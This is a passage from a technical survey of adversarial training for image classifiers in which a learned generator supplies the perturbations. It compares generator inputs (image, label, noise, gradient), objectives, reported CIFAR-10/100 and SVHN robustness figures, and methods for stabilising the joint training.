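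How the training is run seems to matter more than the generator's input. In Wang and Yu's main CIFAR-10 experiment, a classifier also trained with an image generator of this design kept 44.28% accuracy under PGD, about 11 points above the 33.38% in the table. That gap is more than twice the full spread between inputs. Wang and Yu do not explain it, though they remark that step sizes and the number of updates affected the solution more than the architecture did.

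### Random noise and an optimal-transport distance

Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, made the case for random noise and gave the generator a different goal. Their generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation with a small decoder of four layers. They avoided tanh because, in their experience, it drove most values to exactly −1 or 1 and so made the perturbations too alike. Instead they clip each value to the budget. (Clipping has its own drawback, since a value beyond the limit receives no gradient at all.)

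The generator is trained to move the classifier's internal representation of the pictures. Let $f(x)$ be the features of picture $x$, the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its last layer. For a batch of $n$ pictures, the cost of matching clean picture $i$ with perturbed picture $j$ is the squared distance between their features:

$$c_{ij} = \| f(x_i) - f(x_j^{adv}) \|_2^2.$$

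The optimal-transport distance is the lowest total cost of turning the set of clean features into the set of perturbed ones:

$$\mathcal{D}(\mu, \mu_{adv}) = \min_{T} \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{j=1}^n T_{ij}\, c_{ij}.$$

$\mu$ and $\mu_{adv}$ are the distributions of clean and perturbed features in the batch, and $T_{ij} \ge 0$ is the weight moved from clean picture $i$ to perturbed picture $j$. With equal weights, each row and each column of $T$ sums to $1/n$. Baytaş and Deb approximate the minimum with 100 rounds of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales rows and columns in turn.

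Suppose a batch has two pictures whose features are the single numbers 0 and 4. If a perturbation moves them to 1 and 3, the optimal plan matches each picture with its own altered version, and the distance is 1. If it moves the first to 4 and the second to 0, the optimal plan matches each picture with the altered version of the other, and the distance is 0. But if the pictures belong to different classes, the classifier now gets both wrong. The distance measures how far the batch as a whole has moved, which is related to misclassification but can be 0 even when both pictures are misclassified. Its advantage is that it can be computed without labels.

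The labels enter through the classifier's loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(x_{adv}, y) + \mathcal{D}(\mu, \mu_{adv}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on perturbed pictures. Clean pictures appear only in the second term, which pulls the features of perturbed pictures towards those of clean ones. In each round, the generator takes one step to increase $\mathcal{D}$, and the classifier then takes one step to decrease $\mathcal{L}_{total}$. The two networks oppose each other on $\mathcal{D}$ alone, so this is not a zero-sum game like Wang and Yu's. Baytaş and Deb stress that they do not use the gradient of the classifier's loss to make perturbations. But as in Wang and Yu's method, the gradient that updates the generator still passes back through the classifier.

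They tested the method on a wide residual network at a budget of 8/255. Besides FGSM and PGD they used CW, an attack named after Carlini and Wagner that works with the raw scores of the classes instead of cross-entropy. For CIFAR-10 they set their results beside earlier figures for PGD adversarial training:

| Attack | Robustness-via-Synthesis | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
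| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| CW, 20 steps | 41.21% | 46.99% |
| CW, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |

Clean accuracy is almost as high as the 94.42% from ordinary training. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. It falls by 20 points when PGD goes from 7 to 100 steps, compared with about 4 for PGD adversarial training, and more steps might well lower it further. Under CW, the ranking of the two methods reverses. On two other datasets, however, the method was more accurate than PGD adversarial training under 100 steps of CW, with 38.25% against 22.87% on CIFAR-100 and 46.33% against 41.60% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

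Baytaş and Deb removed parts of the method to find out how much of the robustness comes from the generator. Without $\mathcal{D}$ in the classifier's loss, CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD dropped from 57.50% to 24.55%. With $\mathcal{D}$ in the classifier's loss but a generator trained on cross-entropy, it was 52.01%, so most of the robustness on CIFAR-10 comes from the extra term in the classifier's loss. On SVHN, the generator's goal also mattered, and replacing it lowered accuracy from 60.53% to 29.29%. They did not compare random noise with an image input, so the experiment does not test their argument for ignoring the image.

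They also trained with label smoothing, which gives the correct class a target probability below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Label smoothing alone can raise accuracy under gradient attacks. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that softened labels raised the robust accuracy of an otherwise ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 4.60% to 16.67%. With AugMix, a method that mixes altered copies of each picture, the figure rose from 3.75% to 44.15%. Neither result involved training on adversarial perturbations.

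A similar doubt applies to Feature Scatter, an earlier method that computes its perturbations from gradients and from which Baytaş and Deb took their distance measure. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) credits training on optimal-transport perturbations with high robustness when combined with label smoothing, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports signs of gradient masking in Feature Scatter. Neither finding is about Baytaş and Deb's own classifier, but both are reasons to distrust its results under short attacks.

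### Diversity, cost and the limits of ignoring the image

Random noise is the only one of the three inputs that yields different perturbations for the same picture. Baytaş and Deb argue that a classifier needs this variety, because PGD repeatedly perturbs pictures in similar directions and a generator conditioned on a picture may settle on one subtle change. The random vector can be short. The generator in *NAG* (2017) turns ten random numbers into perturbations of 224 by 224 pixels that differ visibly from one another.

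Baytaş and Deb checked the variety of their perturbations by making 100 for each CIFAR-10 test image and measuring how far each one moved the features. The average distance fell during training, while the spread of the distances stayed about the same. This is only indirect evidence of variety, since perturbations can move the features by different distances in the same direction.

A generator that sees the label can vary its perturbation by class. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single universal perturbation harmed some CIFAR-10 classes far more than others and did not reduce accuracy on birds. With a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or less in every class. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) applied the same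 approach to the larger images in ImageNet and fooled classifiers on 34% to 51% of them.

Benz and colleagues then trained a classifier jointly with ten such perturbations, a setup equivalent to Wang and Yu's label generator without the network. Compared with training on a single perturbation, this raised a wide residual network's accuracy under a universal attack from 89.8% to 94.8% and its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 94.9%. They tested only universal attacks, not PGD. They noted that class-wise perturbations are of little use to a real attacker, who would first need to know each picture's correct class, but this does not limit their use in training, where the labels are available.

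*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes a generator that takes both the image and the label and outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel. The trainer uses these to draw a random perturbation.

Leaving out the image reduces the generator's computation, which was Baytaş and Deb's other reason for doing so. The reduction is small in Wang and Yu's design, where the encoder does only a few percent of the multiplications and the six residual blocks do most of the rest. Each generator update also needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, whatever the generator's input. For a single universal perturbation, Shafahi and colleagues avoided these extra passes by taking the gradients for the perturbation and the classifier from the same backward pass. This added almost nothing to the training time, whereas alternating the two updates doubled it. However,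 accuracy under universal attack was 86.1%, compared with 91.8% for alternating updates.

In *The Power of Many*, Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for an image generator by training it beforehand. They trained the generator for ten epochs against a classifier whose weights were randomly reset at the start of each epoch, then froze the generator and used it to perturb training images. The final CIFAR-10 classifier had 92.29% accuracy on clean images and 48.83% under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.03, though its training also included softened labels and other alterations. A frozen generator cannot adapt as the classifier learns. Benz and colleagues blamed the same limitation for the small gains of earlier defences that trained on precomputed universal perturbations.

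Of the image, the label and random noise, only the image lets a generator tailor its perturbation to each picture. Jiang and colleagues also tried two generators, one that receives only the image and one that receives the gradient as well. *GENADA* (2026), an attack on time-series classifiers, applies its generator several times, each time to the series it has just altered. A theorem in the paper bounds the gap to the best perturbation by two errors, one from the generator's limited ability to approximate that perturbation and the other from incomplete training.

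Training on perturbations that ignore the image gives a classifier much less protection against per-image attacks. Shafahi and colleagues' classifier, trained on a universal perturbation, kept 91.8% accuracy under universal attack but only 17.2% under 20-step PGD. A PGD-trained classifier kept 86.1% under universal attack and 45.8% under PGD. PGD training also protects against universal perturbations because a per-image attack could have chosen the same perturbation. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise found that ordinary adversarial training was surprisingly effective against universal perturbations, but that it reduced clean accuracy more than necessary.

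Wang and Yu's noise generator also ignores the image, yet the classifier trained with it kept 35.16% accuracy under PGD, about twice that of Shafahi and colleagues' classifier. Wang and Yu ran the attack for 10 steps instead of 20, and they used a different network, a clean loss and a gradient penalty. Any of these could explain the higher accuracy.

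## Generators that use the classifier's gradient

A generator whose only input is an image has to store all its information about the classifier in its parameters, and that information goes out of date as the classifier learns. Several research groups therefore also gave the generator the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM builds its perturbation from the same gradient, and a trainer can recompute it for every batch.

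The two-point example shows how the gradient helps the generator. With weights (2, −1), the gradient has signs (−, +) at the + point and (+, −) at the − point. A generator that copies these signs and scales them to the budget produces the most harmful perturbation for each point. When training moves the weights to (2, 1), the signs at the + point become (−, −), and the perturbation changes with them without any update to the generator. The loss is then 0.598, the worst case for the new weights, whereas the image generator's outdated perturbations caused a loss of only 0.437. Copying the signs also works on the new + point at (−0.1, −0.7), where it raises the loss to 0.744, whereas the image generator lowered it. The gradient depends on the current weights, the picture and the label, so this generator avoids both lag and poor generalisation in this example.

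Copying the signs of the gradient is the best possible attack here only because the classifier is linear. For a real network, it gives FGSM. Let $s$ be the sign of the gradient at the clean image. A generator that outputs $\tanh(a s)$ comes arbitrarily close to $s$ as $a$ grows, so the best generator that receives the gradient causes at least as much total loss as FGSM. It can cause more if it learns how the gradient changes farther from the clean image. A generator of limited size that receives only the image is not guaranteed to match FGSM.

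Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier per batch, whereas seven-step PGD needs seven of each. The extra computation can be even smaller if the objective includes a clean loss, as Wang and Yu's does, because the backward pass that computes the parameter gradients for clean pictures can also compute the pixel gradients. However, a generator that needs the gradient can attack only classifiers whose parameters the attacker has, so Wang and Yu's comparison with a black-box attacker no longer applies.

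### A size penalty instead of a budget

The idea of feeding the gradient to a generator is older than Wang and Yu's work. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, trained a classifier in alternation with a generator whose only input was

$$\Delta = \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $F_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This gradient points in the opposite direction to the loss gradient, since the loss is $-\log F_y(x)$. Eight convolutional layers turn it into a perturbation $G(\Delta)$, and the generator's training minimises

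$$L_G = F_y\big(x + G(\Delta)\big) + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2.$$

The first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label. The second grows with the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

The method has no fixed perturbation budget. The generator's final tanh lets its output reach 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so only the penalty, weighted by $c$, keeps the perturbation small. If $c$ is too low, the generator produces huge, trivial perturbations, and if $c$ is too high, it outputs zero. Lee and colleagues had to search for a value in between.

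The classifier minimises the average of its cross-entropy on clean and perturbed pictures. Each training step updates the generator once and the classifier once. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the generator would stay near its optimum as long as the classifier changed slowly. But their learning rates, one millionth for the generator and one thousandth for the classifier, fit this reasoning badly.

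Wang and Yu objected that the two networks in this method optimise different objectives. The generator minimises the probability of the correct label plus a penalty on the size of its perturbation, while the classifier minimises a cross-entropy with no such penalty. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the results on equilibria in zero-sum games do not apply. For example, if the probability of the correct label falls from 1% to 0.01%, the classifier's cross-entropy doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the probability term in the generator's objective falls by less than 0.01.

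That mismatch may even help. The generator gains almost nothing by making a wrong answer more wrong, so its training concentrates on pictures the classifier still gets right. Shafahi and colleagues achieved something similar by capping the loss on each picture. The missing budget is a more serious problem, because without a fixed $\varepsilon$ the generator's success doesn't establish anything definite about the worst case at 8/255 or any other stated limit.

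Lee and colleagues saw an advantage in the generator's ability to adapt the size of the perturbation to each picture. A tiny change to some pictures is enough to fool the classifier, while others are still classified correctly after a large one. Fast gradient methods change every picture by the same amount. In a first test against a fixed, undefended classifier, the generator's perturbations lowered accuracy more than fast-gradient perturbations of equal size, at least when the perturbations were small.

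The evidence for robustness is thin, however. The only attack on the finished classifiers was a single gradient step scaled to a fixed Euclidean length, computed on the classifier itself or on another network. The jointly trained classifier did better under this attack than one trained with FGSM. But Wong and colleagues found that robustness to a one-step attack can vanish under PGD.

Joint training had a clearer effect on clean accuracy, raising it from 77.48% to 80.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.32% to 50.44% on CIFAR-100, averaged over 50 runs with a deliberately small network. Training with FGSM raised it by less than one percentage point on either dataset. Adversarial training at the usual budgets tends to lower clean accuracy, so the rise suggests that the penalty kept the perturbations mild. Joint training took three to four times as long as training with FGSM.

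### Image-only, gradient and two-step generators

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (published as *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*), Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave the generator the image as well as the gradient and returned to a hard limit on the perturbation's size. They treated the generator as a learned optimiser that replaces a hand-written rule such as PGD and can learn structure shared by the best perturbations of different images.

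They compared three generators with the same convolutional network $g_\phi$, whose output passes through tanh and a scaling by $\varepsilon$. The image-only generator computes $\delta = g_\phi(x)$. The gradient generator computes

$$\delta = g_\phi\big([x,\; \nabla_x \ell(D_\theta(x), y)]\big),$$

where the brackets mean that the network receives the picture's three colour channels and the gradient's three channels stacked together. The two-step generator uses the same network twice:

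$$\delta^{0} = g_\phi\big([x,\; \nabla_x \ell(D_\theta(x), y)]\big),$$

$$\delta = \Pi\Big(\delta^{0} + g_\phi\big([x+\delta^{0},\; \nabla_x \ell(D_\theta(x+\delta^{0}), y)]\big)\Big).$$

The two-step generator perturbs the image, recomputes the gradient at the perturbed image, and adds a second output. The update follows the form of PGD, including the projection $\Pi$, but uses a learned step instead of the sign of the gradient. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two steps because training has to propagate gradients back through the whole chain, which requires a lot of computation as the chain grows.

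A training step with the gradient generator needs three forward passes:

1. The clean pictures go through the classifier, and a backward pass returns the gradient of the loss for each pixel.
2. The pictures and their gradients go through the generator, which outputs the perturbations.
3. The perturbed pictures go through the classifier, which gives the adversarial loss.

The generator's update then raises the classifier's loss on the perturbed images, and the classifier's update lowers it. The training objective includes no loss on clean images, so the classifier trains only on perturbed ones.

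Jiang and colleagues trained a wide residual network with each generator and attacked it at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, just under 8/255. They trained each classifier five times and reported the worst result. A dash marks a figure they did not report.

| Dataset | Perturbations in training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – |
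| CIFAR-10 | Image-only generator | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient generator | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-step generator | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 62.68% | 23.75% | 22.06% | 25.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gradient generator | 62.18% | 28.67% | 26.69% | 29.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | Two-step generator | 60.95% | 31.03% | 29.75% | 32.28% |

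The classifier trained with the image-only generator is about as accurate on clean images as an ordinary classifier, but it has no robustness. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training being unstable without the gradient. Wang and Yu obtained very different results with a generator that also received only the image. A later section covers this conflict.

When the generator uses the classifier's gradient, the method beats the PGD baseline on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 comparison is weaker because Jiang and colleagues took the baseline figure from Mądry and colleagues instead of training that classifier themselves. On CIFAR-100, they trained their own baseline with ten-step PGD. Under either PGD attack, the gradient generator beats that baseline by about 5 points and the two-step generator beats it by more than 7. Both needed less training time than PGD.

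Jiang and colleagues measured the gradient's value more directly by using each trained generator to attack the CIFAR-10 classifier from the same training run. The gradient generator cut accuracy to 49.68%, compared with 51.17% after 20 steps of PGD, and only the 100-step attack lowered it further. One gradient and a pass through a small network were therefore more effective than 20 gradient steps, although the steps were short (0.003 each) and the generator had the advantage of training against this classifier. The two-step generator cut its own classifier's accuracy to 52.71%, close to the 52.12% from 100-step PGD.

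The generator's architecture also mattered. A faster, slimmer version shrinks its features to half the image's width and height and then enlarges them again. Its training was unstable at first, and Jiang and colleagues suspected that the shrinking destroyed information. Adding a shortcut that feeds the image and the gradient straight to the last layer fixed the instability. With the slim gradient generator, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 53.02% under 20-step PGD and 42.72% under CW. Using a second gradient had helped the larger generator, but it hurt the slim one, lowering these accuracies to 46.12% and 40.82% and clean accuracy to 75.36%.

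The generator can also use a gradient other than that of the classification loss. Jiang and colleagues applied their method to adversarial interpolation training, which perturbs a picture according to how similar its features are to those of another, randomly chosen picture, and gave the generator the gradient of that similarity. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 67.84% to 79.20% under 100-step PGD and from 61.69% to 73.46% under 100-step CW. These figures are far higher than the others in this section and deserve suspicion. The method also softens the labels, giving the correct class a target of about 0.56 instead of 1, which can by itself raise accuracy under gradient attacks.

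### The gradient in Wang and Yu's game

None of these experiments used Wang and Yu's objective, so they do not show whether the gradient would have helped with that objective. *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier* (Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud, 2023) kept the objective, including the clean loss, and changed the generator's input. It tested four inputs on CIFAR-10: the image, the image with random noise, the sign of the loss gradient, and the image with the sign of the gradient.

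Zhao and colleagues also trained two generators at once to supply perturbations to the same classifier. Earlier work on image generation had suggested that pairing networks makes training steadier and outputs more varied. They report no comparison with a single generator, so the effect of adding the second is unknown. Their classifier was a small convolutional network, and the perturbation budget during training was 16/255, twice the usual size.

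Generators given the gradient produced more robust classifiers than generators given only the image, and adding the image to the gradient made little difference. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to the gradient supplying the direction of the first step in a multi-step attack, which leaves the generator to find only the later steps. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they found that training with an image-only generator also gave considerable robustness.

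The study's best-documented classifier trained for 100 epochs against generators that received only the sign of the classifier's gradient. It kept 57.41% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255, 45.6% at 8/255 and 23.71% at 16/255. Running PGD for 1,000 steps changed these figures by less than half a percentage point, so the attack had probably converged. But the study's only baseline was a classifier with ordinary training. Without a PGD-trained classifier of the same design, the results do not show that training against a generator works as well as training against PGD.

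Joint training lowered the network's accuracy on clean test pictures from about 81% to about 70%, while its accuracy on the training pictures rose from about 81% to more than 90%. Zhao and colleagues tried weight penalties against this overfitting without much success. They said they had no explanation for it, but suspected that the generated pictures follow a different distribution from real ones and shift the classifier's decision boundaries.

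Between 100 and 300 epochs of training, accuracy under FGSM rose while accuracy under PGD fell slightly, and the gap was widest at large budgets. Zhao and colleagues hypothesised that the generator came to reproduce the FGSM direction and that the classifier learned to handle that one direction. This is plausible because a generator that receives the sign of the gradient already has the FGSM perturbation and can easily learn to copy it. The gradient provides a useful floor early in training, but it can then turn joint training into plain FGSM training, which leaves the classifier weak against PGD. Wong and colleagues found an extreme form of this weakness.

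After 300 epochs, though, the generator was still doing more than copying, at least on the one picture of a ship that Zhao and colleagues examined. Its perturbation changed the label at a smaller size than FGSM's did, but PGD's changed it at a smaller size still. The generator's perturbation also looked smoother than the other two.

### A learned starting point for FGSM

A generator can also provide the starting point for an ordinary attack. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced the random starting point that Wong and colleagues had used in FGSM training with the output of a generator. They call the method FGSM-SDI, for sample-dependent initialisation.

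The generator is a small network of three layers. It receives the picture $x$ and the sign $s_x$ of the loss gradient, and outputs a starting perturbation $\eta$ within the budget. FGSM then takes one step from there:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\, g_\phi(x, s_x), \qquad \delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(D_\theta(x+\eta), y))\big).$$

With a budget of 8 levels, Wong and colleagues' step length of 10 can take a perturbation past the limit. If the generator starts a pixel's perturbation at +5 and the new gradient is positive, the sum is 15 and the projection reduces it to 8. If the gradient is negative, the perturbation ends at −5. From a start of −5, the same two gradients lead to +5 and −8. The start therefore affects the final perturbation directly, and it also determines where FGSM computes its gradient.

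The generator trains to raise the loss at $x+\delta$, and the classifier trains to lower it. The generator learns only through $\eta$, because the sign function is flat almost everywhere and passes no gradient back. Where the projection has cut off a pixel value, no gradient passes through $\eta$ for that pixel either. In the example, the start of +5 receives a gradient when it ends at −5, but not when the projection cuts it off at 8.

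Jia and colleagues measured how much each input helps by removing it. They tested a residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for comparing robust accuracy across papers, with no hand-set parameters. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD and for the final one. Clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint, and a dash marks a training time they did not report.

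| Perturbations in training | Clean | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 73.81% | 37.07% | 0.00% | 51 |
| FGSM, start from image only | 73.34% | 36.72% | 0.00% | – |
| FGSM, start from gradient sign only | 86.08% | 44.26% | 44.26% | – |
| FGSM, start from image and gradient sign | 84.86% | 48.50% | 47.91% | 83 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.28% | 44.47% | 44.14% | 77 |
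| PGD, 4 steps | 86.15% | 45.11% | 44.60% | 119 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 82.32% | 48.68% | 48.93% | 265 |

This comparison is the best evidence that the gradient helps, because only the generator's input changes, while the network, the training and the attack stay the same. A starting point computed from the image alone is no better than a random one, and the classifier loses all its robustness before training ends. Using the gradient's sign prevents this. With the sign alone, the method performs as well as two-step PGD, as one might expect, since two-step PGD also computes roughly a gradient followed by a gradient step. Adding the image gives about 4 more points.

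Ten-step PGD was still slightly ahead but took three times as long. On a larger network, FGSM-SDI reached 51.17% after 533 minutes, and ten-step PGD reached 51.67% after 1,914. Jia and colleagues attributed FGSM-SDI's lead over two-step PGD to its more varied perturbations, because PGD's first step has a fixed length and uses only the signs of the gradient. Step sizes may also explain part of the lead, since their two-step PGD moved by half the budget each time and so reached the limit only where both gradients had the same sign.

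Jia and colleagues found that robustness improved as they updated the generator less often, until they reached one generator update for every 20 classifier updates, after which it declined slightly. This is surprising because Wang and Yu's generator needed several updates for each classifier update. Jia and colleagues don't explain the result, but the gradient input may be the reason, since it reflects the classifier's latest changes even when the generator's parameters stay the same. The final FGSM step also uses the current classifier, regardless of the generator's state.

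### Learned update rules and attack settings

The remaining methods compute more gradients to get a stronger attack. Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, made the generator recursive and random. It perturbs a picture repeatedly, starting each round from the previous result and using the loss gradients. An additional term in its loss rewards variety among the perturbations, as Baytaş and Deb note. The classifier trains on the perturbed pictures.

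Jang and colleagues reported better robustness than earlier defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, under white-box and black-box attacks. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, reran the published code and could not confirm an advantage over PGD training. They blamed the convolutional generator because they considered its 500,944 parameters hard to train inside a min-max problem, and they proposed a much smaller network.

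Xiong and Hsieh observed that PGD's fixed step size is not ideal. On MNIST, they chose each step by a line search, which shortens the step until it raises the loss sufficiently. Training with this attack raised accuracy under PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%. A line search is too slow for routine training, so they trained a recurrent network to choose the steps. Such a network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next.

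Their network treats every pixel value separately, with the same parameters for all of them. For one pixel value at step $t$, let $g_t$ be the loss gradient and $h_t$ a memory of ten numbers. The network computes

$$\delta_t = \tanh(V h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t),$$

and the attack moves the pixel value by $\delta_t$ and projects it back to the budget. $V$ and $U$ have 10 entries each and $W$ has 100, which makes 120 parameters in all. (As printed, the first move is zero, because the memory starts at zero.) The network has no view of the rest of the picture, so it cannot learn visual patterns. It learns only how to turn a history of gradients into a step.

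Xiong and Hsieh left out the bias terms that such networks normally contain, so that the step is zero when the gradient and the network's memory are both zero. Near a maximum of the loss, the gradients shrink and the pixel value should settle, but a bias term would keep pushing it away.

The attack runs for ten steps. The classifier's update lowers the loss on the final perturbed picture. The recurrent network's update raises a weighted sum of the losses from all ten steps, with weight $t$ on step $t$. This favours the final result but also rewards a fast start. In the paper's plots, the learned attack gained its lead over PGD mainly in the first few steps.

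They tested the method with the usual min-max objective and with TRADES, a variant that adds a penalty to the clean loss for differences between the classifier's outputs on clean and perturbed pictures. For two network designs, the table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy under any of their five white-box attacks at 8/255.

| Objective | Inner attack in training | VGG-16 | Wide residual network |
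|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | PGD | 40.75% | 45.13% |
| Min-max | Generator of Jang and colleagues | 34.27% | 44.19% |
| Min-max | Recurrent network | 42.89% | 45.98% |
| TRADES | PGD | 45.94% | 52.68% |
| TRADES | Recurrent network | 47.23% | 54.11% |

The recurrent network improves on PGD by 0.9 to 2.1 points in every row. This gain is small, and changing the objective from min-max to TRADES helps more than changing the attack. The recurrent network also roughly doubles the training time, because every step still needs its own gradient. Epochs with the generator of Jang and colleagues took about seven times as long as those of the recurrent network under the min-max objective.

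The recurrent network has a clearer advantage as an attack. Against the PGD-trained VGG-16, ten steps of the network cut accuracy to 41.07%, compared with 42.32% for ten steps of PGD and 40.75% for a hundred. Running the network for 40 steps, more than it was trained for, cut accuracy further, to 40.70%.

In *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a strategy network outputs the settings of the attack rather than the perturbation itself. PGD computes the perturbation with those settings, and the classifier trains on the result. Earlier researchers had found that keeping the same settings throughout training limits robustness, and had changed them by hand from one stage to the next, but this took expertise and brought limited gains. The strategy network instead chooses the settings as training proceeds. If a setting is a whole number, like the number of PGD steps, no gradient passes through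 it, so a strategy network can't learn to set it the way a perturbation generator learns. It has to learn from the losses that its different choices produce.

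## Running the joint training and keeping it stable

After choosing an objective and the generator's input, one must still decide how the two networks take turns training. If the classifier learns much faster than the generator, the perturbations soon become too weak to be useful for training. If the networks learn at similar speeds, they can cycle, each adjusting to the other without settling. Wang and Yu gave the generator extra steps so that it would keep up, and added a penalty to the classifier's loss to reduce the cycling.

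### The training loop

Both networks start from random weights. Wang and Yu did not train the classifier on clean pictures beforehand, or the generator against a fixed classifier. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 64 pictures with their labels.
2. Perturb the batch with the generator, compute the classifier's loss on the result, and take one gradient step on the generator's parameters to raise that loss.
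3. Repeat step 2 on the same 64 pictures until the generator has taken five steps. The classifier's parameters stay fixed throughout.
4. Take one gradient step on the classifier's parameters to lower the sum of the clean loss, the loss on the perturbed pictures (with λ = 1) and a penalty on the generator's gradient (with weight γ = 0.01).

The paper doesn't specify which network moves first, which should matter little over 200,000 iterations. On MNIST, Wang and Yu found that more generator training made the classifier more robust, so they ran five rounds of five generator steps for each classifier step. The other settings also vary by dataset:

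| Setting | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, 0-to-1 scale | 0.3 | 0.05 | 8/256 |
| Generator steps per classifier step | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Classifier's optimiser | SGD, momentum 0.9 | SGD, momentum 0.9 | SGD |
| Classifier's learning rate, first half | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Classifier's learning rate, second half | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Generator's optimiser | SGD, momentum 0.9 | SGD, momentum 0.9 | Adam, β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.999 |
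| Generator's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Weight decay, both networks | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters down the gradient computed on one batch, and momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Adam also divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Each half of training lasts 100,000 iterations. For CIFAR-10, the full run makes 256 passes through the 50,000 training pictures. Wang and Yu shifted these pictures by up to four pixels and flipped them at random. The generator's learning rate stays constant, so in the second half of training the generator moves ten times as fast relative to the classifier as it did in the first.

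### Why the classifier overpowers the generator

When the classifier and generator each got one update per round, the classifier tended to get ahead of the generator. Part of the reason is the cross-entropy loss. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's raw score has size $1-p$. The slope is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The generator's gradient passes through this slope, so the generator learns less from each step as the classifier gets better at handling the current perturbations.

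Generative adversarial networks have the same weakness. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) describe how a discriminator can reject artificial images so confidently early in training that the generator receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the usual fix together with the original design. It gives the generator a different objective, whose gradient stays large when the discriminator rejects the generator's images. Wang and Yu kept one objective for both networks and compensated with extra steps. Using Adam for the CIFAR-10 generator may also have helped them, because Adam's steps do not shrink in proportion when all the gradients shrink.

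The generator also has a harder task than the classifier. The classifier only has to correctly label the pictures that the current generator perturbs, while the generator has to find a new pattern once the old one fails, as in the two-point example when one weight changed sign.

Wang and Yu took all five generator steps on one batch, instead of one step on each of five batches, so that the generator would learn how to raise the loss on that batch. This makes the method a little more like PGD. It also means the classifier trains on perturbations tuned to the current batch, which may be stronger than those the same generator would produce for new pictures.

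### A penalty on the generator's gradient

Extra steps make the generator stronger, but they do not stop the two networks from undoing each other's progress. Suppose a classifier update lowers the loss but leaves it rising steeply in some direction of the generator's parameters $\phi$. The generator then moves in that direction and raises the loss again, the classifier responds, and training zigzags. Wang and Yu therefore made the classifier minimise

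$$F(\theta, \phi_k) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta, \phi_k)\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the generator's current setting and $F$ is the shared objective. The added term is gradient regularisation. It is large when a small change to the generator would raise the loss a lot, so it steers the classifier towards parameters that leave the generator little to gain.

To update the classifier, the trainer needs the derivative of this term with respect to $\theta$. Write $g_j = \partial F/\partial \phi_j$ for the entries of the generator's gradient. By the chain rule,

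$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\, \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_j g_j^2 = \gamma \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \phi_j}\, g_j ,$$

so the full update, with learning rate $\eta_D$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_D\big[\nabla_\theta F + \gamma\, \nabla^2_{\theta\phi}F\; \nabla_\phi F\big].$$

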